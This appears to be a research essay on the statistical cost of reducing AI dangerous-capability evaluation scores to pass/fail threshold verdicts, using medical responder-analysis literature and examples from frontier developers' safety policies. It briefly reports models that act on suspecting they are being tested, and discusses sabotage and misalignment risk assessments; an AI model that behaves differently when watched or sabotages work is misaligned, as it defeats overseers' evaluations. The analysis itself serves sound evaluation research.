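A cut at the mean loses the least power because the curve is highest there, so a small shift moves the most patients across the line. Two standard deviations out, so few patients are near the line that the drug barely changes the count. Altman and Royston's rule that a split at the median wastes a third of the data also comes from the top row, where the exact figure is 1 − 2/π, or 36%.

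Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, derived the same formula from correlations. He assumed two jointly normal variables, cut one of them, and calculated how much of the correlation remained. In his main example, a study of 80 people has 78% power to detect a correlation of 0.30. Cutting one variable at its mean reduces the power to 57%, the same as a study of 50 people with full scores. Cutting it one standard deviation from the mean reduces the power to 43%, equivalent to 35 people. Cutting both variables at their means reduces the power to that of a study of 32 people with full scores. An AI analyst would cut both variables by sorting models into "large" and "small" and counting how many in each group had crossed a threshold.

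The derivation assumed a small shift, but the formula is still fairly accurate for larger ones. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated the patients needed for 90% power with the cut-off 0, 1 or 2 standard deviations from the midpoint between the two groups. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, a comparison of averages needs 526 patients per group, while the pass/fail comparisons need 827, 1,204 and 4,053, or 1.6, 2.3 and 7.7 times as many. For a shift of a full standard deviation, a comparison of averages needs 21 patients per group and the pass/fail comparisons need 34, 53 and 200. The last is about 9.5 times as many, so the formula understates how many more patients a distant cut-off requires when the effect is large.

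Much of the loss comes from having only two categories. Altman and Royston note that with four or five groups the loss can be quite small. For normal scores, four equal-sized groups keep 86% of the efficiency and five keep 90%. A developer unwilling to publish exact scores could therefore publish score bands, which would lose much less efficiency than a pass/fail result.

### Cutting an average

In the trial, the analyst who applied the cut-off to every score still had 2*n* pass/fail results to count. A developer adds up a model's scores on 200 tasks and applies the cut-off only to the total, which leaves one pass/fail result per model.

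Suppose an older model has a true success rate of 40% and its successor 55%, and each takes 200 independent tasks. The difference between their scores has a standard error of

√(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The true gap of 15 points is 3.04 standard errors, so a test on the scores detects it with probability Φ(3.04 − 1.96), or about 86%.

The small-shift formula doesn't apply to the verdicts, because 15 points is more than four times the standard error of either model's score, but we can calculate the chance that the verdicts differ directly. With a score threshold of 60%, the older model has practically no chance of crossing. The newer one crosses only if it scores at least five points (1.42 standard errors) above its true rate, which happens about 8% of the time. In the other 92% of cases, both verdicts are "not crossed", and the record shows no sign of the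 15-point jump.

With the threshold at 50%, the newer model crosses about 92% of the time and the older one almost never does, so the verdicts differ about 92% of the time. (These figures move by a point or so depending on whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as a crossing.)

A well-placed threshold detects a real difference between models more often than the test on the scores does, 92% of the time compared with 86%, but it also reports far more false differences. If two models both have a true rate of exactly 50%, each has an even chance of passing, so their verdicts differ half the time. The test on the scores would report a difference between them only 5% of the time.

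| Score threshold | Verdicts differ when true rates are 40% and 55% | Verdicts differ when both true rates are 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 45% | 92% | 14% |
| 50% | 92% | 50% |
| 55% | 50% | 14% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 65% | 0.2% | almost never |
| None (test on the scores) | 86% | 5% |

An analyst who treats disagreement between two verdicts as a sign of a real difference therefore can't control the false-alarm rate. It can be anywhere from near zero to 50%, depending on how close the models are to the threshold, which the analyst can't tell from the verdicts alone. Counting only the cases where the newer model crossed and the older one didn't still leaves a false-alarm rate of up to 25%. The analyst can't switch to a stricter setting, because two verdicts can only agree or disagree. At a 50% false-alarm rate, a test on the scores would detect the 15-point gap about 99% of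 the time, compared with 92% for the verdicts.

Moving the threshold from 60% to 50% raised the chance of different verdicts from 8% to 92% without any change in the models. Developers usually set a threshold above what their current models can do, which makes it poor for comparing them, because the verdicts will nearly always be the same until one of the models gets near the threshold.

None of this matters much if the only question is whether the newer model has reached 60%. Its true rate is 55%, and the pass/fail result correctly puts it below 60% in 92% of cases.

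A developer can also make the mistake of choosing the threshold after seeing the results. If two models score 45% and 48% and the developer then sets the threshold at 47%, the verdicts will differ. Altman and Royston warn medical researchers against the same practice of trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the most convincing result. Choosing a cut-off this way exaggerates the difference between groups and makes the confidence interval too narrow.

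### The argument over responder analysis

Medical statisticians have argued about this for decades, mostly over "responder analysis", in which a trial measures something continuous, such as blood pressure, and then classes each patient as a responder if the improvement exceeds a set amount. Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, estimates that this requires at least 40% more patients, and more if the cut-off is badly placed. The formula gives a somewhat higher minimum of 57% for normal scores.

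Senn also objects to how people interpret the result. A trial can class 40% of patients as responders even if every patient gained the same true benefit, because measurement error can put some above the threshold and others below it. The 40% therefore doesn't show that the drug works for only 40% of people. Similarly, the two identical models at 50% can receive different verdicts, one "crossed" and one "not crossed", purely by chance. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, a paper on Alzheimer's trials, extends the objection about lost power to time-to-event analyses.

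The practice continues despite the criticism. In *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, Erik van Zwet (2026) describes a study he did with Senn and Frank Harrell, covering 21,435 randomised trials from Cochrane, a large collection of systematic reviews in medicine. Two thirds of the trials had a binary outcome. These had more patients on average than the trials with continuous outcomes, yet their standard errors were larger and they found statistically significant effects less often. The three statisticians conclude that researchers enlarge their trials to make up for binary outcomes, but not by enough. The comparison is rough, because some outcomes, such as death, really are binary, and trials that use them may differ in other ways too.

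Cohen points out that cutting a crude score adds a further error to the measurement error it already contains. He therefore calls it a misconception that cutting is justified when a measurement is too crude to deserve a precise number. An AI developer could easily make that argument about a benchmark score that shifts with every change of prompt. But if a model's score could be off by seven points, a pass/fail verdict near the threshold is unreliable too, and it omits the number that would warn a reader of this.

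A better defence of cut-offs, as with diagnoses in the Alzheimer's trials, is that people find the result easier to interpret. In *Numbers needed to treat calculated from responder rates give a better indication*, Moore, Moore and colleagues (2008) reanalysed a trial of the painkiller etoricoxib in people with knee arthritis. On average, the 60 mg dose reduced pain by 22 points more than placebo on a 100-point scale. Pain fell by at least half in 49% of people on that dose and 11% of those on placebo.

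Moore and colleagues also suggest that responder analysis "seemed to be more sensitive" than average scores. Their figures don't support this if "sensitive" means statistical power. They list the share of patients who reached each level of relief, in steps of ten percentage points, which is enough for a rough check. If each patient sits at the midpoint of a step, and anyone who got no better counts as zero, average relief comes to about 46% on 60 mg and 17% on placebo. That difference is 6.8 standard errors. The difference in responder rates at the 50% cut-off is 6.0 standard errors, and none of the other cut-offs does better. Using the best available cut-off therefore lost as much power as discarding about a quarter of the patients. Moore and colleagues do say that their study was exploratory, covered only one trial, and would need confirming on a larger set.

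Another reason regulators have asked for responder analyses is that a very large trial can produce a statistically significant difference in average scores that is too small for any patient to notice. Snapinn and Jiang show that even a demanding definition of "responder" doesn't solve this problem, because the usual test on responder rates, like the test on averages, checks whether the difference between the groups is zero. In a large enough trial, a trivial difference in responder rates will be significant too. They recommend testing the scores first, to establish whether there is an effect, and then judging its size from the average difference and from responder rates at several cut-offs.

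A researcher can estimate a pass rate from the full scores instead of counting passes, as with tumour progression in cancer trials. Peacock, Lo and Sauzet (2015) propose a "distributional approach" in *Making core outcomes more clinically meaningful*. If scores are normally distributed, a researcher can estimate their average and standard deviation from all the data and use these to calculate the share of patients beyond any cut-off. This keeps most of the power, provided that the scores are close to normal. *Improving the power of clinical trials of rheumatoid arthritis* applies a related method to trials that must report whether patients reached a set improvement.

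### When a cut-off costs little, or helps

The efficiency formula assumes normal scores, and for some other distributions the answer reverses. If the scores have density *f*, share below the cut-off *F* and standard deviation *σ*, the same derivation gives

relative efficiency = *σ*²*f*(*c*)² / (*F*(*c*)[1 − *F*(*c*)]),

with *c* now in the original units. For a cut at the centre of a symmetric distribution this becomes (2*f*(0)*σ*)². *Asymptotic Comparisons of Tests*, a set of lecture notes, reaches that expression by comparing the *t*-test, which uses the average, with the sign test, which only counts how many observations are above zero.

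| Distribution of scores | Efficiency of a cut at the centre |
|---|---|
| Uniform (flat, no tails) | 0.33 |
| Normal | 0.64 |
| Logistic (slightly heavier tails) | 0.82 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavy tails) | 2.00 |

The Laplace distribution has a height of 1/(2*b*) at its centre and a standard deviation of *b*√2, where *b* sets its width. Twice the height times the standard deviation is √2, and squaring gives 2. With Laplace scores, an analyst who records only whether each score is above or below the cut-off therefore needs half as many observations as one who averages the scores. A few extreme scores can shift an average a long way, but each counts as only one observation above or below the cut-off. With still heavier tails, the advantage can be arbitrarily large.

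The advantage for Laplace scores disappears, however, once the cut-off is 0.29 standard deviations from the centre. The efficiency is 0.28 at one standard deviation and 0.06 at two, both worse than for normal scores. An analyst worried about extreme values can instead rank the observations, which requires no cut-off. The Wilcoxon test compares the ranks in two groups. Lecture notes by Breheny give its efficiency relative to the *t*-test as 0.96 for normal scores and 1.5 for Laplace scores, so it loses little efficiency when scores are normal.

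Heavy tails are not a concern for the share of 200 tasks that a model solves, because the score must lie between 0% and 100%. They could matter for quantities such as the time or money a model spends on each task, where a few runs may use a hundred times as much as the rest.

A cut-off can also detect an effect with fewer subjects than a comparison of averages when the effect is large but confined to a few of them. Suppose a drug does nothing for 90% of patients and raises the scores of the other 10% by three standard deviations. The average rises by only 0.3 standard deviations, and the treated group's scores become more spread out, which makes the rise harder to detect. A comparison of averages needs about 245 patients per group for 80% power. A cut-off two standard deviations above the placebo average needs only about 140, because few patients on placebo score that high, while most of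 those the drug helps do. A cut-off at the placebo average would need about 1,570.

So the cut-off helps only if the researcher knows roughly what scores the helped patients will have. A researcher who expects a rare, large effect but can't say how large can instead use tests that rank all the scores and give much more weight to the top ranks. *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007) discusses these tests, which are far more powerful than ordinary rank tests when only a small fraction of patients respond dramatically.

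Differences in spread can also favour a cut-off. A reader of van Zwet's post gave an example of two groups with practically the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2. A cut-off at −0.5 puts 31% of one group and 40% of the other below it, a difference that can be detected with about 440 people per group. A *t*-test would find almost nothing, because the averages hardly differ. Van Zwet replied that whether this is good or bad depends on the context. It could well be good in a dangerous-capability evaluation. If a change in elicitation left a model's average performance the same but made its attempts more erratic, more of them would reach a high level, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one such attempt.

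The last exception is when something changes at the cut-off. Cohen allowed that splitting scores can strengthen a relationship in which the outcome jumps once a score reaches some level, though he thought that modelling the jump from the full scores was still far better. Snapinn and Jiang accept a cut-off when a test value determines whether a patient goes into hospital or has surgery. The share of patients past that value is then worth knowing despite the loss of power, because passing it changes their treatment. Crossing a threshold also has consequences under a safety policy that requires stronger safeguards above a certain score.

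## How AI developers turn evaluation scores into threshold verdicts

The calculations so far applied one cut-off to one score. In practice, a developer simplifies its results several times before reaching a threshold verdict, and the last step is usually a human judgement.

### Six points where information is lost

In the cyber example, suppose the developer gives every new model ten attempts at each of the 200 tasks and also runs it on three other cyber suites. Turning the raw attempts into a list of verdicts takes six steps.

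| Step | What the developer discards | Does the public usually see it? |
|---|---|---|
| A run becomes a success or a failure | How far the model got, how it failed, what the attempt cost | A few example transcripts at most |
| Several runs become one task result | How often the model succeeded | Rarely |
| Tasks become a suite score | Which tasks the model solved | Rarely |
| The developer compares the score with a score threshold | The gap between them | Yes, if the developer has set a threshold and publishes both numbers |
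| Several suites become one determination | How much each result counted | Reasons in prose, without weights |
| A series of models becomes a list of determinations | How much each model improved on the last | Only if the developer keeps using the same tests and publishes the scores |

Unless the developer scores partial progress, a run in which the model breaks into the network but never finds the string counts the same as one in which it does nothing. Developers sometimes also reduce finer scores to two categories. Anthropic did this when it measured how often its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 and that Anthropic published the share scoring 6 or higher, which was 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The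 cut-off is meaningful because 6 is where the suspicion starts to affect what the model does, but a transcript that scores 5 still counts the same as one that scores 1.

The rule for combining runs can greatly change a task's score. If a model solves a task in three of ten runs, the task scores 0.3 under an average, 0 under a majority rule, and 1 under a rule that counts any success. The last rule suits a developer worried about attackers who can keep trying, but it is poor for comparing models because it gives the same score to a task solved in three of ten runs and one solved in nine.

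A suite score of 45% could mean that a model solved only the easy tasks, or that it solved some of the hardest and failed some easy ones. An outsider who has only the suite scores of two models also can't compare them task by task. When both models took the same tasks, that comparison usually gives a narrower interval for the difference between their scores.

Developers also choose which version of a model to report. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 from different points in training and, for many dangerous-capability evaluations, reported whichever scored highest, according to the *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. This is cautious when deciding about one model, but it biases the score upwards. If five equally able snapshots each had an independent error of 3.5 points, the highest score would overstate their true ability by about 4 points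 on average. The real bias would be smaller because snapshots that take the same tasks share some of their error. The bias would make a later model tested at only one snapshot appear to have improved less than it had.

Outside evaluators sometimes see more than the public does. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator, the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member (METR, 2026).

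The developer then has to combine the results of the four cyber suites. Suppose the model has an even chance of crossing the score threshold on each suite, independently of the others. It gets the verdict "crossed" about 6% of the time if the rule requires crossing all four, and about 94% of the time if one is enough. A developer that doesn't state its rule in advance can therefore justify either verdict from much the same results.

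### How the frameworks define a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons, and the higher one if it can substitute for the few hundred specialists whose expertise is needed to develop new kinds. The third covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe, because people rely on them heavily enough and they are capable enough of subterfuge. The fourth covers models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, though Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether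 a model has crossed a threshold.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers would pose anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

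OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its version of September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and leaves the decisions to internal governance councils. Both companies revise these documents, so some of the definitions may have changed since. The three are easiest to compare on AI research:

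| Company | Capability threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automation |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: the equivalent of giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
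| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI substantially accelerates AI progress compared with historical rates, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI at roughly comparable cost |

Several of these definitions contain numbers, but none of the numbers is a test score. "A fifth of the time" describes how often something happens in the world, which no set of tasks measures directly. To apply the definitions, each company's evaluators choose score thresholds for their tests, and the company can overrule those thresholds.

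Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" on early-warning tests, below the capability level itself. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the capability level. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as "High" in biology as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Recording these two verdicts as "not crossed" and "crossed" would omit that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold and that OpenAI's classification was precautionary.

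The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, developers must define measurable tiers of risk based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and report the results to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest tier reached so far, which would be hard to do from past verdicts alone. Developers can choose their own tests and score thresholds. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that the regular risk reports Anthropic now publishes appear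 broadly consistent with the code.

### The verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether a model had crossed AI R&D-4, its capability threshold at the time, which was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. The model had roughly reached the score thresholds, but Anthropic's staff didn't believe it had the capability. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, the company would have to describe the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had mitigated them.

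Anthropic had been using benchmark tasks to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. The tasks were much shorter than a researcher's projects, so a model that failed them could not do a researcher's job. Passing them does not settle whether a model has reached the threshold, because a model can succeed at many short tasks and still be unable to manage months of work with colleagues.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated evaluations. On a task that involved speeding up code for AI chips, the model made the code 427 times faster in one experimental setup. The score threshold was a 100-fold speedup, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes the company's statement that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", which therefore no longer helped to rule out that it had reached the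 capability threshold.

So Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job with the tools available then or soon afterwards. Their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so at least half thought it had at least doubled their output.

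The survey repeated the losses in the table above on a small scale. For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's criterion was that most respondents should think the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job and that most should put the productivity gain below threefold. A model could have met that criterion even if a quarter of the staff who used it every day thought it could do the job, which would have been alarming. For Opus 4.6 the respondents were at least unanimous, but there were only 16 of them. Even if they had been a random sample, a count of zero out of 16 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of all staff holding the opposite view, and the staff could all be wrong.

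Internal teams wrote up the evidence, another team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. They determined that the model "does not cross" the threshold or the equivalent one for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added, repeating its words about Opus 4.5, that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". On 10 February, in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling them out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. It had promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not depend on those assessments alone. The report was modelled on the one that AI R&D-4 would have required, so Anthropic took part of the action that its policy reserved for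 a crossed threshold, even though it had determined that the model did not cross it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to release the model once its rule-out tests stopped working. He still thought the release was probably the right decision and that other developers' systems were worse.

METR (2026) made a more detailed criticism in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up research substantially, and so increase the danger, well before it automated the work completely.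 METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it did so because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

Outsiders couldn't check much of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the internal research tests and the full survey.

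### Five versions of a policy in five months

Two weeks after the statement about subjective assessments, Anthropic replaced the policy. In October 2024, it had already stopped specifying evaluations in advance because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Instead, it relied on a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.

In its announcement of Version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says preset capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to gather more evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone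 of ambiguity" and says it weakened the public case for action by other companies and governments.

The company's other main reason was competition. It argued that the world might be less safe if it paused to add safeguards while less careful developers carried on. Williams and Freund report a further justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to avoid a verdict of "crossed", which could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

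| Version | Date in 2026 | Main change relevant to verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Replaces two AI research thresholds with one: compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year. Introduces risk reports every three to six months |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Specifies that the doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
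| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely, and changes the rules for updates between risk reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Excludes the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing |

Anthropic made the April clarification after readers pointed out that the wording could mean doubling either researchers' output or the rate of progress. The difference is large, because the first need not lead to the second. In the company's example, if the computing power and efficiency behind AI normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of growth into one, for an 81-fold increase.

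The July change narrowed the threshold further. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but a chip shortage halved it, Anthropic would not count this as a crossing, since the two effects might keep cancelling out. The company says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to Version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They came to see it more favourably, partly because the old policy had an escape clause and partly because they preferred an honest statement of constraints to a promise Anthropic might not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The new policy requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or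 if a model crosses the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report.

The new rules also contain vague thresholds. Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company did not meet this requirement with Claude Mythos Preview in April.

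Because Anthropic revised its threshold, readers can't compare its verdicts over time. "Not crossed" meant in February that a model couldn't replace a junior researcher, but in November it meant that AI progress hadn't doubled. If Anthropic had kept running one sufficiently hard evaluation suite, readers could still compare the scores from both dates despite the change in threshold.

### Determinations since the rewrite

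Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and determined that it had not crossed the higher of the two weapons thresholds, which the company calls CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results of one exercise, in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility rating of any team's report to date | 3 out of 10 |
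| Estimated time to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 in one scenario, 14 of 16 in the other |

Anthropic also found that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The low feasibility ratings support the verdict, but the time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next. With so few participants, some of that increase could reflect who took part.

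Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher score would have changed it. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes". That is a little unfair, since Anthropic publishes detailed reasoning, but his objection is valid. Without a score threshold, a reader can't tell how close the model came to a different verdict or how much better the next model would have to be.

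He rejects the verdict on AI research. Days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was accelerating AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A threshold of "double" falls inside that range, so an analyst who compared the estimate with 2 would get "not crossed", with little confidence. But the policy's threshold is based on a different quantity. Since July, Anthropic has required progress to be twice as fast as both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Research could go 1.9 times faster than it would without AI and still not meet that requirement. The dispute is partly about what to measure, so a more precise estimate of the acceleration wouldn't settle it.

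METR had also tested the model. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks whose results can be checked, and thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit this summary before METR approved it. METR doesn't issue the threshold verdict. METR (2026) stated that its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

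Many verdicts on less capable models involve no threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model didn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 began its assessment by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. If the stronger model is safe enough, the weaker one probably is too, provided it doesn't behave worse. The company needs both models' scores to make these comparisons.

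Anthropic also describes risk in grades. In April it called the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and by November it rated the risk of misalignment from Mythos 5.2 as "low". Grades can show some changes in risk that a yes-or-no verdict would hide. But Anthropic's grades have no stated boundaries, while Altman and Royston's categories were ranges of a measured score, so their point that four or five categories lose much less information than two doesn't quite apply here.

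### How mechanical the verdicts are

None of Anthropic's verdicts described here followed automatically from a score. Opus 4.6 roughly reached its score thresholds, but its verdict was still "not crossed". Anthropic published no score threshold for Mythos 5.2's biology scores, and Opus 4.8 passed by comparison with a stronger model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment with an argument built on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT agent as "High" was also a judgement.

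The efficiency formula for a cut-off therefore describes only the fourth of the six steps, in which the developer compares a score with a score threshold. It can't be used to calculate the power or false-alarm rate of a final determination, because nobody can repeat the chief executive's decision on many similar models to see how often it changes.

This also changes the comparison with Alzheimer's trials. A final determination is closer to a clinician's diagnosis than to an event computed from the scores, because it may draw on things that the tests miss. Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 in their own work and seen it fail in ways that a saturated benchmark couldn't detect. Their judgement could therefore be more sensitive than the scores, like the diagnoses in Caputo and colleagues' simulation.

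Anthropic's threshold verdicts may deserve less trust than a clinical diagnosis, though. In a blinded trial, clinicians don't know who took the drug and apply the same criteria at every visit. Anthropic's decision-makers know which model they are judging, face the burdens of a "crossed" verdict, and have revised the criteria several times within a year.

Evaluators can also make better judgements when they have scores. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability without harder tasks. It concluded that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results were consistent with the model improving on earlier ones roughly in line with the trend.

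## Testing whether one model is below a threshold

An evaluator can use a one-sided hypothesis test to assess whether a model's true success rate on a certain kind of task is below the score threshold. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) takes this approach.

### Assuming the model is dangerous

In a rule-out test, the evaluator tries to reject the null hypothesis that the model's true success rate *p* is at or above the threshold *p*<sub>0</sub>. The evaluator rejects it only if a model at *p*<sub>0</sub> would rarely score as low as the tested model did. With an error rate of 5%, the test wrongly clears a model exactly at the threshold at most 5% of the time, and a more capable model less often.

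In the cyber suite, a model with a true rate of 50% solves 87 or fewer of the 200 tasks about 4% of the time, and 88 or fewer slightly more than 5% of the time. The evaluator therefore clears a model only if it solves 87 or fewer. The model that solved 90 scored below the threshold but fails the rule-out test.

An evaluator who starts from the opposite assumption, that the model is safe, gets very different results. To be significantly above 50%, a model would have to solve at least 113 of the 200 tasks. On a suite of 10 tasks it would have to solve 9, so a model that solved 8 would show "no significant evidence" of crossing the threshold. A developer who treats that as proof of safety can get a better result by running a smaller test. Under a rule-out test, a model that takes 10 tasks can solve at most one and still pass, and small suites clear hardly anything:

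| Independent tasks | Most a model can solve and still pass | Chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 (25%) | 13% |
| 50 | 18 (36%) | 34% |
| 100 | 41 (41%) | 62% |
| 200 | 87 (43.5%) | 86% |

The last column is the statistical power of the test. A model that fails a small rule-out test may well be safe, so "not cleared" doesn't mean "dangerous". *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems that support medical decisions, has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the confidence interval includes the threshold. What a developer should do in that case depends on its decision rule.

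### When the model never succeeds

For some tasks, such as taking over a whole corporate network, even a success rate of 5% might be too high. Evaluators of such tasks often see no successes at all. If a model fails all of *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is the rate at which this would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

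If a model fails all ten trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 trials, all of them failures. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", approximates the bound as 3/*n* when all *n* trials are failures.

With fewer than 59 trials, an evaluator can't clear any model against a 5% threshold, however weak the model is. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to data from published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a capability's absence were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

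With the minimum of 59 trials, a single success prevents the evaluator from concluding that the model is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 1%, well below the threshold, would succeed at least once in 59 trials 45% of the time. An evaluator who plans 124 trials and allows up to two successes has the same 5% error rate and would correctly conclude that the 1% model is below the threshold 87% of the time.

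Ten attempts is a realistic number for expensive tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version then became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, also in 3 of 10 attempts.

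If the earlier version had also made ten attempts and failed them all, that result would have been compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The difference between none out of ten and three out of ten isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.21 by Fisher's exact test). So the newer version may have gained the ability, or the older one may have had some of it and failed every attempt by chance.

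### Ten runs of the same task

All ten attempts also used the same simulation, so they show how often the model completes that simulation but very little about how it would do on a different industrial system. The same problem arises, less severely, when an evaluator runs each task in a suite several times. Some tasks are easy for a model and others are beyond it, so runs of the same task tend to have similar results. The within-task correlation *ρ* measures this similarity, from 0 (the runs are independent) to 1 (every run of a task has the same result).

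For *T* runs of each task, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*T* − 1)*ρ*.

With 20 tasks, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 runs provide as much information about the average as 200/5.5, or about 36, independent trials. More runs of the same tasks hardly help, because even an unlimited number would provide no more information than 20/0.5, or 40, independent trials.

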